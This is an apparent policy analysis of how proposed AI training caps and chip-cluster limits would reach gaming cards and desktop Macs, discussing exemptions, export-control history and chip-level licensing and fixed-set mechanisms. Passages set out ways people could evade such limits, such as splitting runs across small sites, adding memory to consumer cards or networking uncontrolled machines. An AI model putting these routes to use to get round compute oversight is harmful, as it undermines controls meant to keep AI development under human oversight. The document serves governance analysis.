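# Governing consumer hardware once it falls under AI chip limits

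## How a limit on AI training comes to cover ordinary computers

Limits on AI training, which so far exist only as proposals, would cap how much computation a developer may use to make a single AI model. They are meant to prevent the creation of AI systems that people could not control, while still allowing the narrower systems that people use as tools. The proposals limit computation because inspectors can count it. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, only a handful of companies make them, and nobody can copy a chip as they can software. In practice, a limit on training therefore becomes a limit on how many AI chips anyone may hold outside monitored sites.

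The graphics card in a gaming computer performs the same arithmetic as a data-centre AI chip, though more slowly and with less memory. Rules written for data centres may eventually cover gaming cards, then workstations, then laptops. A government could exempt personal devices and accept that some forbidden training will happen on them, require controls built into consumer chips, limit the chips' speed, register their owners, or restrict the research that makes small amounts of computation dangerous. Whether it must choose among these options depends on how its limit on AI training works.

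### Two proposals for a cap

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues for "Tool AI", meaning systems that may be extremely capable but do not combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. A tool-only AI regime is a set of rules that permits narrow or tool-like systems and forbids the development of general, autonomous or superintelligent ones.

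The unit for such rules is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic such as one addition or multiplication. Total FLOP measure the size of a training run, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure the speed of the hardware. *How to not build AGI*, the chapter on enforcement in Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a hard cap of 10^27 FLOP on the computation that goes into any model's output, which was larger than any training run up to that time, and another of 10^20 FLOP/s on the rate at which a model runs. Under the rules in the essay's appendixes, if a small model learned from a large one, the training FLOP of both count toward the small model's total, so a developer cannot get under the cap by shrinking a forbidden model. The appendixes would also require any cluster of chips with high-speed links and a capacity of 10^18 FLOP/s to get regular permission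 from a remote "governor" to go on computing.

A more detailed proposal sets its limits much lower. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty article by article for the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce three thresholds:

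- Above 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, a developer must report a training run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site. Smaller runs need no permission.
- Above 10^23 FLOP, the coalition forbids post-training, which means further training of a finished model. This ceiling exists mainly for models that predate the agreement. The public already holds many of them, and no treaty can recall them, but it can forbid large modifications.
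- Above 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold, the coalition forbids training altogether, apart from carve-outs for things like self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

The top threshold is a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Some models had passed it before the draft appeared, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues estimate took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. They set the threshold low as a buffer against better training methods.

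### From a cap on training to a limit on chips

No inspector can see a training run in somebody's garage. Inspectors can find chips, or records of their sale, and a multiplication connects the two:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak rate of each chip × utilisation × time

Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so in real work they achieve only a share of their peak rate, called utilisation. Once a regulator decides how long a secret run could plausibly last, the cap on FLOP determines how many chips people may hold without supervision.

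Chips differ in speed, so the draft counts them in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing rate of an Nvidia H100, a standard data-centre chip that runs at 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, where each number takes up 16 binary digits. The same chip runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so raw speeds are hard to compare. The draft therefore uses Total Processing Performance (TPP), a rating from US export rules that multiplies operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers. An H100 has a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824, and its 8-bit speed gives practically the same result.

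The draft's limit is 16 H100-equivalents, or a TPP of 253,184. Any set of AI chips above that is a covered chip cluster and must be kept in a declared facility under monitoring. Scher and colleagues estimate what the limit permits by assuming 16 H100s use 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, assumptions they call realistic but optimistic. Together the chips perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, reaching 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in two years.

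Scher and colleagues do not discuss two consequences of this arithmetic. The first is that the same 16 chips pass the 10^23 ceiling on post-training in 73 days, which is much easier to hide than a two-year run. The second is that training time also depends on numerical precision. In 16-bit arithmetic the two years become four, but newer chips can work in 4-bit arithmetic, and a cluster with the same TPP would then need only one year, if training at such low precision produced a usable model.

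### Why sixteen

Scher and colleagues give several reasons for setting the limit at 16 H100s. It fits the training thresholds, because people with undeclared chips could reach the lowest threshold but would find the highest "somewhat impractical". They also think anything 16 H100s can train in a realistic time probably poses minimal risk, as long as the draft's separate ban on certain AI research holds.

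Another reason for setting the limit at sixteen H100s is that it would affect few members of the public. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, very few individuals own that much computing power, and nobody would exceed the limit by keeping a few old games consoles. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce, because smaller sites are harder to find. Authorities can easily find a site with 100,000 chips and can probably find one with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Sixteen is therefore a compromise between safety and enforceability, and they concede that the coalition may have to lower the limit, perhaps to eight.

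The limit could come to cover ordinary computers quickly. In an emergency, the head of the coalition's technical body may immediately change the size at which a cluster is covered. The change lasts thirty days unless the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, approves it for longer.

Most work on enforcement focuses on data-centre hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of verification methods for AI agreements, excludes consumer graphics processors (GPUs) and leaves for further research whether they could be used to break the rules. But consumer hardware can come under a limit like the draft's in three ways: the chips get faster, the definition covers devices because of their memory or location, or regulators lower the limit.

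### Faster cards

Aguirre concedes in *Keep the Future Human* that, as hardware improves, his system would "catch" smaller and smaller clusters, or even individual GPUs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes Nvidia's leading gaming GPUs as already not dramatically less powerful for AI than its leading data-centre chips, and arguably better value. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), using figures from 2022, equates 100 high-end gaming GPUs with 33 H100s. Anyone who wants to verify the use of tens of AI chips must therefore also make sure that nobody is secretly assembling 100 gaming cards.

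One hundred of Nvidia's current top consumer cards would equal 42 H100s. Manufacturers advertise the largest number they can, and Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* specification gives 3,352 trillion AI operations per second. That figure assumes 4-bit numbers and sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips part of the arithmetic when enough of the numbers are zero. TPP excludes sparsity, which halves the rate to 1,676 trillion. Multiplying by four bits gives a TPP of 6,704, or 0.42 H100-equivalents per card. The 16-bit rate of 419 trillion in HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs* gives the same TPP when multiplied by 16.

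Thirty-eight RTX 5090 cards exceed the draft's limit. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 32 GB GPU Unleashed For $1999 US* reported a launch price of $1,999. At that price, the cards would cost about $76,000 without the computers to put them in, compared with the $500,000 Scher and colleagues had in mind.

The rating somewhat overstates the card's speed in AI training. HMC Tech also lists a slower 16-bit mode, at 209.5 trillion operations per second, in which the card adds up its results in 32-bit numbers for accuracy. Developers generally train in this mode, and the H100's figure of 989 trillion is for the same mode. In that mode, it would take 76 cards to match 16 H100s. But the draft's formula depends only on the length of the numbers that the chip multiplies, so the legal count would be 38.

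### Memory and location

The draft's original definition of a covered cluster measured only speed. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes how an evader could spread one training run over thousands of small sites, each slower than 16 H100 chips, and deny everything if inspectors found one. To close this loophole, MIRI added a second test, based on accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to an AI or graphics chip, which limits the size of model it can hold. Any set of chips with more than 1,280 GB of this memory, the amount in 16 H100s, now counts as a covered cluster, however slow it is. MIRI estimates from a simulation that the change nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and forces the evader to use five times as many sites.

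The new memory test changes little for top gaming cards. Forty RTX 5090s, with 32 GB each, hold exactly 1,280 GB, so a forty-first would exceed the memory limit, but the speed test applies before then. Two cheaper cards from the same range, the RTX 5070 Ti and the RTX 5070, have more memory relative to their speed, so they exceed the memory limit before the speed limit. The table uses the ratings in PC Gamer's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090* for the rest of the range.

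| Device | TPP | H100-equivalents | Memory | Number that exceeds the speed test | Number that exceeds the memory test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 0.42 | 32 GB | 38 | 41 |
| RTX 5080 | 3,602 | 0.23 | 16 GB | 71 | 81 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 2,812 | 0.18 | 16 GB | 91 | 81 |
| RTX 5070 | 1,976 | 0.12 | 12 GB | 129 | 107 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | no published rate | – | 256 GB | – | 6 |
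| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | no published rate | – | 512 GB | – | 3 |

The memory test takes effect in the last two rows. PetaPixel's *Apple's New Mac Studio Supports Up to 512GB of Unified Memory* (2026) reported Apple's new desktop machine in August. Three of these machines in the largest configuration hold 1,536 GB, enough to form a covered cluster on a single desk.

That assumes their memory counts. A Mac has no separate graphics memory. Teknófilo's *Apple presenta el Mac Studio con M5 Ultra* explains that the main processor, the graphics processor and Apple's Neural Engine share one pool, which is why the machine can load models that would normally need a server with several GPUs. The draft does not define "accelerator memory". Read by function, the phrase covers all 512 GB, because the graphics processor can reach it. MIRI's post, however, paraphrases the test as one of "high-bandwidth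 memory", the industry's name for a type of stacked memory found in data-centre chips. Neither Macs nor gaming cards contain that type, so on this reading the test would miss consumer hardware altogether. Apple adds to the confusion by advertising "high-bandwidth unified memory". The functional reading fits both the treaty text and its purpose better, because an evader cares how large a model a site can hold, not how the memory is stacked. Shared memory therefore probably counts, but an agreement would have to make that explicit.

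The Mac falls far short of the limit on speed. Apple's *Mac Studio* specification lists the chip's cores and memory bandwidth, but not enough to calculate its total processing performance (TPP). Three machines would exceed the limit on speed only if each were faster than five H100s. If an M5 Ultra were only as fast as an RTX 5090, it would take 38 machines.

Price still keeps most people from buying this much hardware. The 512 GB machine starts at $22,299, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (2026), so three cost about $67,000. The equivalent model cost $9,499 in March 2025, but a memory shortage led Apple to withdraw that option for several months and then bring it back at more than twice the price. Because prices can rise like this, consumer hardware may not come under the limit at a steady pace.

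Under the draft, chips form a cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 Gbit/s in total, or if they work together over any network. The bandwidth threshold is meant to be above the speed of home internet connections, and it is, but cables between desktop computers can exceed it. According to Engadget's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review*, the machine's Thunderbolt 5 ports run at up to 120 Gbit/s. Apple promotes linking several machines this way, and Teknófilo reports that in the company's own tests four of them ran AI models up to three times as fast as one.

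Chips in the same place can count as a cluster even if nothing connects them. One of the draft's examples of a covered cluster is three eight-chip H100 servers "residing in the same building", and the definition doesn't mention a common owner. Taken literally, it covers a gaming café with 40 top-end machines, or a shop with 40 boxed cards in the stockroom. Scher and colleagues plainly did not intend this, since they wanted a limit that regular people would not cross, and a later draft could fix it with a few words about ownership or use.

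### A limit that falls

Regulators may also lower the limit in response to algorithmic progress, which lets a developer train a model of given ability with less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation required falls threefold each year. If the limit stays at 16 units, a model that took two years to train on 16 unmonitored H100s would take eight months after one year of progress, 81 days after two, and 27 days after three. To keep the training time at two years, the coalition would have to divide the limit by three every year.

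The next table does this, then repeats it for methods that improve twice as fast. It keeps hardware constant, so the fall comes from the limit alone.

| Years of progress | Limit at 3× a year | RTX 5090s that exceed it | Limit at 6× a year | RTX 5090s that exceed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 38 | 16 | 38 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 13 | 2.7 | 7 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 5 | 0.44 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.07 | 1 |

At the slower rate, the limit after three years still permits a computer with one RTX 5090 but not one with two. After four years, it falls to 0.2 units, which is low enough to cover both the RTX 5090 and the RTX 5080. At the faster rate, the limit covers every card in the earlier table after three years, down to the mid-range RTX 5070.

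Computers with large memories come under the limit sooner. The draft states both of its tests in H100-equivalents, so lowering the threshold from 16 also lowers the memory allowance unless the coalition separates the two. If progress is threefold each year, the allowance falls from 1,280 GB to 427 GB after one year, 142 GB after two and 47 GB after three. A 512 GB Mac Studio would exceed it after the first year, a 256 GB one after the second, and a 128 GB one with the M5 Max, a chip Apple also uses in MacBook Pro laptops, after the third.

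Starting with a higher limit gives more time, though perhaps less than one would expect. Aguirre's licensing threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s equals about 1,000 H100s or 2,400 RTX 5090s, which is 63 times the draft's limit. His appendixes allow an international agency to lower the computation limits to compensate for better algorithms. If the agency also cut the licensing threshold threefold each year, it would fall to the draft's limit of 16 H100s in just under four years.

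Faster chips shorten all of these periods because their effect multiplies that of the falling limit. If consumer cards doubled in speed while the limit fell threefold, a cluster would need only one-sixth as many cards to reach the limit. Scher and colleagues want their research ban partly so that the limit never has to fall far enough to cover consumer computers. They are unsure whether anyone could monitor those computers, and they consider it morally undesirable to try.

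## Exempting personal devices and accepting some leakage

When a limit on AI chips starts to cover home computers, the simplest response is to exempt them. This would lead to some leakage, which is forbidden AI training or use on devices the regime does not control. A government could keep its cap on training and inspect only clusters of chips. It could also raise the chip limit whenever ordinary products reach it, or leave personal computing alone altogether and build defences against whatever people make with it.

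### Inspecting only clusters

MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, already exempts small collections of chips from monitoring. Chips outside a covered cluster can stay where they are, provided that their owners do not network them into a larger cluster, rotate them among sites to avoid inspection, or use them for prohibited training. The owner of a gaming computer would therefore not be inspected but would still be subject to the cap. Someone who trained a forbidden model at home would break the rules, though probably nobody would notice.

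Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and they would object even if it were possible, calling it "certainly not morally desirable".

The draft does not give the moral reason for exempting personal devices, but its methods for checking declared facilities suggest one. These include in-person inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and heat, chips that the coalition can disable remotely, and repeat runs of workloads to check that their owner described them honestly. A company can put up with this in a data centre, but in a home, inspectors would be looking through someone's letters and photographs on a machine that almost certainly has nothing to do with AI training.

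Arms control offers a precedent for exempting what inspectors cannot check. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because, as Scher and colleagues note, they were difficult to detect. The superpowers kept testing underground, and in 1974 they agreed on a separate treaty to limit those tests to 150 kilotons. Exempting home computers carries a similar risk that forbidden work will move to machines that nobody monitors.

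Under the draft, governments would still have to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, to catch people who assemble a cluster from small purchases. If that threshold applies to the whole purchase, a customer would exceed it by buying three RTX 5090s at once. Scher and colleagues chose not to require formal registration of chips outside clusters, partly because they expect few to remain once governments have catalogued the clusters. That may be true of H100s, which companies mostly buy for data centres, but not of gaming cards, most of which have never been in a cluster.

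Other clauses of the draft conflict with the exemption. Its definition of an AI chip includes GPUs without separating gaming cards from data-centre models, and it requires governments to track every newly made AI chip until it is installed in a declared facility. Governments must also give 14 days' notice of any transfer of AI chips, at home or abroad. Taken literally, these clauses would ban the sale of new gaming cards to the public and delay second-hand sales by two weeks. Scher and colleagues probably did not intend this, since they left the precise definition of an AI chip to an annex, but the exemption is incomplete until someone writes that annex.

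### Raising the limit

A higher limit would also exempt home computers, and there is a case that 16 H100s is already too low. The largest training runs when the draft appeared used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. On 16 H100s, using 16-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, a run of that size would take about 2,000 years, and the chips would not have enough memory for it anyway. Models of that size had not caused a catastrophe, so the limit could arguably rise until such a run took, say, 50 years. If training methods were ten times better than today's, that limit would be 64 H100s, four times the draft's.

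The weak point is that the higher limit allows for only a tenfold improvement in methods. At threefold a year, developers would use that up in just over two years, so the limit is safe for fifty years only if the ban on research works almost perfectly. Scher and colleagues also start from a much lower ceiling, 10^24 FLOP, because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous and they consider it far worse to guess too high than too low. The higher limit would not help owners of home computers for long. Exceeding it would take 152 RTX 5090s instead of 38, but if the coalition then cut the limit threefold every year, the number would be back to 38 after 15 months.

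Governments have previously raised computing limits to exempt consumer products. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", which could help other countries design weapons. It rated them in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, and applied strict limits to some 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. In early 1999 exporters needed a licence to sell computers rated above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in these countries, or above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers. They also had to notify the government of any sale above 2,000 MTOPS.

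Consumer products were about to pass the lower figure. *Letting the Chips Fall Where They May* (Sanger, 1999), in the *New York Times*, reported that the Commerce Department had found Sony's forthcoming PlayStation 2 powerful enough to require notice before anyone shipped it to China. A Chinese officer could still get one from a toy shop in Hong Kong, which Washington still treated as a safe destination.

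The Clinton administration announced higher limits that July. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta, Commerce Secretary William Daley* (1999), Daley showed reporters a PlayStation and said the old rules would control it. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, argued that officials could check how a product is used if it sells ten units a month, but not if it sells 100,000 or a million.

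The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) immediately raised the civilian limit to 12,300 MTOPS. It also raised the military and notification limits to 6,500 MTOPS, because computers up to that level were so widely available that the bureau considered them "uncontrollable". This second increase took effect only on 23 January 2000, because the law required about six months' notice to Congress.

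Apple launched the Power Mac G4 during the wait, and even the slowest model was over the old limit. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* describes how the company used this for publicity. "Ban" was an exaggeration for most buyers, because an exporter selling a G4 to a civilian in China had to notify the government first but needed a licence only if the buyer was military or an agency objected. The January increase in the limit exempted the whole range.

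The administration kept raising the limits. The White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (February 2000) reported that the processors in standard personal computers had become eight times faster since the administration's 1995 rules took effect. The administration's security agencies could find no level of computing power that separated militarily useful machines from the rest, so it based its limits on what it could enforce. *Export Controls*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, gives the licence limit announced in August 2000 as 28,000 MTOPS. In January 2001 the administration raised it to 85,000 MTOPS, which the White House described as the level that relatively unskilled people could reach by networking uncontrolled computers.

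The White House's *Export Controls on High Performance Computers* (2001) concluded that there were "no meaningful or effective control measures for computer hardware", mainly because buyers could link ordinary machines into large clusters. The administration proposed to repeal some of the legal requirements and focus controls on software for weapons design. GAO (2001) told Congress that the administration had not adequately justified the new limits.

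Japan's trade ministry classed the PlayStation 2 as a product with possible military uses, and exporters needed a licence for more than $472 worth of such goods. The console cost $376, so anyone who took two out of Japan needed a permit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sony’s High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License*. In April 2000 the ministry simplified the procedure, and the games journalist Quang Hong reported that it had reclassified the console. "It is, after all, a general-purpose product", the minister explained, according to Widescreen Review's *Japan Eases Export Limits On Sony PlayStation2* (2000). The same article reported that Sony already had permission to export to the United States and Europe, and that its officials said the restrictions meant little more than extra paperwork.

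These episodes are good evidence that governments will not keep ordinary products under a limit meant for supercomputers, but weaker evidence that raising the limit is safe. An export control is meant to keep rivals behind, and it can still do some good if it covers only more powerful machines. But a training cap is meant to stop people from building AI with dangerous abilities, and better methods reduce the computation needed to do that. Hamre described a version of this problem in 1999, when he said that smaller machines "just work longer" and that American engineers had designed the stealth fighter on machines rated at about 100 MTOPS.

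Suppose consumer cards become four times as fast in three years, and the coalition raises its limit from 16 to 64 H100-equivalents so that people may own as many cards as before. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, they will be 27 times as efficient by then. A model that once took two years to train on the largest unmonitored cluster would take a week.

A treaty's limit might also rise more slowly than it falls. A new games console would hardly justify using the emergency power in MIRI's draft, and either the United States or China could veto an ordinary change. A limit that rose automatically with the market would avoid the delay, but US defence officials opposed that idea in 1999 because they wanted people to judge each increase.

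### Writing the exemption

Like the Japanese ministry, US export officials now treat some consumer products as a separate category. Their rules have replaced MTOPS with TPP as the measure for AI chips, and the fastest gaming cards score high enough to need a licence for export to China. Chips not "designed or marketed for use in data centers" can qualify for an exception. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants this exception at its discretion.

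A marketing test is easy to understand, but the manufacturer decides how to market its products. It could sell a fast chip as a gaming card even if buyers could also use it for AI. Buyers have good reason to do so, since according to IAPS, high-end consumer GPUs cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre GPUs and offer about three to six times the theoretical performance for the money. Nvidia's driver licence forbids the use of its consumer cards in data centres, but IAPS thinks Chinese companies are probably using such cards for small and moderate AI workloads.

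An exemption could instead depend on memory, covering devices below a certain amount or devices without the stacked high-bandwidth memory that data-centre chips use. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could recognise current AI chips by their large amounts of this memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. Recent gaming cards have such circuits too, so in practice inspectors would have to rely on the memory. A manufacturer could then sell fast cards with little memory for others to upgrade. IAPS cites news reports that Chinese workshops already add memory to consumer cards. A test for stacked memory alone would also exempt a Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory.

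A test based on the interconnect, the links through which chips exchange data, targets what makes many chips useful together. But a designer could leave out the fast link, and buyers could connect the cards through their host computers' ordinary ports. This kind of networking defeated the American hardware controls in 2001. A limit low enough to cover ordinary ports would also cover desktop computers with Thunderbolt, so it would no longer exempt personal devices.

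Form factor, the physical shape of a card, is the easiest feature to inspect. Gaming cards tend to be bulky and carry their own fans, while server cards have to fit closely together in a rack. But the Chinese workshops that upgrade memory also rebuild gaming cards to fit servers, so a rule about shape would make evasion more expensive without preventing it.

Combining several measures does not help if the ranges they cover are too narrow. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes a US tariff on chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second, or with values in a second, similarly narrow pair of ranges. A small change to a chip's TPP or bandwidth could take it outside the tariff. That may not matter for a tariff aimed at a few existing products,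 but a lasting exemption would have to account for chips that companies design once they know its terms.

For this reason, IAPS advised BIS to keep the marketing test for now. It knew of no technical definition that GPU designers couldn't get around, but it wanted BIS to keep looking for one. Until then, a vague test has the advantage that engineers can't be sure how an official will judge a chip's purpose, whereas they can design a chip to stay just under a numerical limit.

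IAPS also recommended that BIS use its discretion more, by refusing the exception for any future consumer card that is highly suitable for large AI workloads and for any buyer on the US restricted lists. IAPS asked manufacturers to make their consumer and data-centre products easier to tell apart. Manufacturers already have a commercial reason to do this, because companies that can use cheap gaming cards will not buy expensive data-centre chips. Nvidia has limited the AI performance of some gaming cards in recent years. But if gaming cards became the only products that manufacturers could sell in China, manufacturers would have a reason to make those cards better at AI.

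US chip rules changed in January 2026, when BIS began to judge applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Mayer Brown reports no change to the marketing test in its account of the new rule. The tariff, introduced the same week, draws a similar distinction, exempting chips imported for "non-data center consumer applications" in the United States. Announcements are a poor guide to which rules are in force. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* notes that worldwide licensing requirements that BIS had promised in May 2025 to rescind were still in the regulations after the January changes.

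A marketing test would be less reliable under a cap on AI training than under export controls. Officials can ask an exporter who the buyer is before a shipment leaves, but an exemption for home computers would cover people who already own their cards and would face no such questions. Under a treaty, each government would also judge how its own manufacturers market their chips, and would be tempted to be lenient.

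### Adapting to what leaks

A government could also stop trying to control what people do on personal computers and prepare for the consequences. It could fund fixes for insecure software, require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, and stockpile protective equipment for epidemics. Most societies manage most dangerous technologies in roughly this way. For example, they do not inspect every home computer to prevent computer crime.

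The best argument for adaptation is that it still works after controls have failed. As training gets cheaper, a regime has to reach further into private life to stop people from building the same model. A hospital that has secured its network doesn't need to know whether an attacker's model was trained at home, came from a foreign government or was stolen. Spending on defence also protects people against models that the public already holds.

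Scher and colleagues support such work but do not think it can replace a ban. They expect AI to make possible some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, that are cheap to use in an attack and impossibly difficult to defend against. Even where an effective defense is possible, attackers may be able to strike before it is ready. It may be possible to secure all critical computer systems, for example, but AI systems that can attack them will probably exist before that work is finished. A superintelligence might also invent new weapons, such as advanced nanotechnology or methods of psychological manipulation. They consider it overwhelmingly likely that at least one catastrophic technology will be too hard to defend against.

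Supporters of adaptation can reasonably reply that home computers are slow, so someone training a model on them should be years behind a licensed developer. Under Aguirre's cap, a licensed developer could use a thousand times as much computation as 16 H100s can perform in two years. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, they would take more than six years to make up that difference. Defenders could use the larger models to find and repair weaknesses before anyone could exploit them with home-trained models.

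MIRI's draft would give defenders much less of a lead because its cap is much lower. They would have to rely largely on models from before the agreement, many of which attackers could also use. Adaptation therefore works better with a high cap, but a high cap allows training on a scale that Scher and colleagues consider too risky even in a monitored facility.

Even when a threat favours the attacker, controls on computers are not always necessary. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials and laboratory work as well as advice, so a government can screen DNA orders without inspecting personal graphics cards. This approach is reasonable for biological weapons if the controls on materials are good enough, but it does not work for an attack carried out entirely in software.

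Adaptation also doesn't work for superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. People adapt to attacks by learning from early ones, but nobody would be left to learn from that one. If a home computer could train such a system, a single leak would be enough. Adaptation can therefore justify exempting personal devices only while they remain far below the computing power needed to train one.

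## Building controls into consumer chips

When home computers become too powerful to exempt, a government could still let people buy them if the chips enforced the limit on training. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature built into a chip that reports or restricts how people use it. With one, a gaming card might need a new licence every month, exchange data quickly with only one other card, or run only approved programs.

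Engineers have designed nearly all of these features for data centres, and homes differ in ways that affect every one of them. Inspectors can check a data centre for altered chips, but they would not routinely visit homes. Home computers also spend time offline, and there are so many that even a rare fault would affect a lot of people. Games use the same matrix-multiplying circuits as AI training, for example to sharpen the picture, so a manufacturer can't switch them off without spoiling the games people bought the card to play.

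### Features in exchange for an exemption

The idea grew out of US export controls. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024), a working paper for the research institute RAND, discusses two technical features that could exempt a chip from export restrictions. One is offline licensing, in which a chip works fully only while it holds a valid digital licence. The other is the fixed set, in which a chip exchanges data at high speed only with a small, predetermined group of other chips.

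This kind of exemption has an advantage over the marketing test in US export rules, because a card that cannot join a large cluster is less useful for large-scale training however it is marketed. The exemption also lets the manufacturer sell a fast product that officials might otherwise keep off the market.

The same month, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made a broader proposal in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) to put a security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless its software was up to date and it had a valid licence where the rules required one. CNAS would use limited mechanisms on consumer GPUs only if those GPUs came under export controls, as the fastest gaming cards now partly do. Like IAPS, it would prefer manufacturers to make their consumer and data-centre designs more distinct.

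In a December 2024 primer, CNAS recommended that the Commerce Department define a set of features that would protect exported hardware from new restrictions. A treaty on AI training could make manufacturers a similar offer, for example by not counting cards that cannot work together at high speed. MIRI's draft treaty would need an amendment to do this, because it counts even unconnected chips if they are in the same building.

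### Offline licensing

A licence for a chip works much like one for paid software, except that the check takes place inside the chip. A typical scheme has five steps:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer stores a secret key in each chip and records the chip's identity.
2. When the owner needs a licence, the chip produces a request containing its identity and a new random number.
3. The manufacturer or a regulator checks its records and returns a small file with the same identity and number, plus an expiry date or a budget of computation. It signs the file with a private key that only it holds.
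4. The chip checks the signature against a public key stored inside it. The owner can't use a neighbour's licence, which has the wrong identity, or an old one, which has the wrong number.
5. The chip counts down the time or computation and then stops, or slows down, until the owner loads a new licence.

The scheme is "offline" because the chip does not need a permanent connection. The owner can download the licence on one machine and carry it to another on a memory stick.

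An expiry date is harder to enforce than a usage budget, because a chip without its own clock has to rely on the computer's, which the owner can set back. A budget of operations or powered-on hours avoids this problem, as long as the chip keeps its count when unplugged.

Some of these controls could work on existing chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a minimal version that a manufacturer could deliver as an update to firmware, the basic software stored on a device. The update would disable AI chips that lacked an up-to-date licence, and it would require only relatively common security features. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a stronger version for future chips, with thousands of small security blocks that each check for permission, so that an attacker could not unlock the chip by defeating just one. Both designs are for AI chips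 in general, and neither would make a controlled gaming card acceptable to its owner.

A gamer with an internet connection might never notice the licence, because the card's driver (the software that lets the computer control the card) could renew it in the background. If renewal failed, a data-centre chip could stop, but a gaming card often runs the display too, so if it stopped, its owner might not be able to see the message asking for a new licence. A consumer version would need a slow mode that kept the desktop running. Renewals would also have to be very reliable. If ten million cards renewed every month, the servers would handle only about four requests a second, but if one renewal in a thousand failed, 10,000 people a month would have a card that no longer played games.

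Chip licences would cause different problems for researchers. A hospital laboratory that keeps its computers off the internet to protect patients' records would have to carry a licence file to every machine. If the licence allowed only a set amount of computation, a long simulation could use it up before finishing.

CNAS sees operating licences as useful when an owner has obtained a chip illegally or refuses a legally required check. In a data centre, inspections and ownership records would give the regulator grounds to refuse a renewal. The regulator would usually have no reason to suspect a home user, so someone training a forbidden model at home might keep having their licence renewed.

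### Fixed sets

A fixed set needs no regulator after the customer buys the card. The manufacturer assigns each chip to a small group and stores the other members' identities on the chip. When two chips connect, each sends the other a random number to sign. They open a fast link only if the signatures match the stored identities; otherwise, the connection is slow.

Limiting how fast chips can exchange data could prevent large training runs because the chips in a cluster have to share results constantly. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests combining this limit, called "bandwidth bottlenecking", with selling chips in fixed sets to prevent unauthorised training of models with military uses.

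Gaming cards make these controls harder to design. Data-centre chips often have dedicated links to one another, which a manufacturer can restrict without affecting anything else. The RTX 5090 has no such link, so it exchanges data with other cards through the slot that connects it to the computer. Games also use that slot to load scenery and characters into the card's memory, so limiting all traffic through it would make the games stutter.

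A manufacturer could hinder AI training across several cards, with little effect on games, by limiting only the data each card sends out. Games load a lot of data into a card but send most of their results to the screen through a separate cable. Cards that train a model together have to send large amounts of data to one another. Most gamers own a single card and would not notice the limit, but a researcher with four cards in one workstation would, as would a video editor whose software copies uncompressed footage back to the main processor.

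Repairs are another difficulty. If one card in a set fails, the owner needs the manufacturer to assign a replacement to the remaining card. The manufacturer has to tell a genuine repair from an attempt to build a larger group, which is easier when the owner is one of a few data-centre customers than when the owner bought the card used from a stranger.

### A card with both controls

Suppose a manufacturer sells pairs of cards with the speed and memory of the RTX 5090. Each card can exchange data with its partner at 64 gigabytes a second, roughly the most a modern graphics slot can carry in one direction. Each card sends all other data, except the picture on the screen, at no more than 1 gigabit a second, the speed of an ordinary home network. It also needs a new licence every 30 days.

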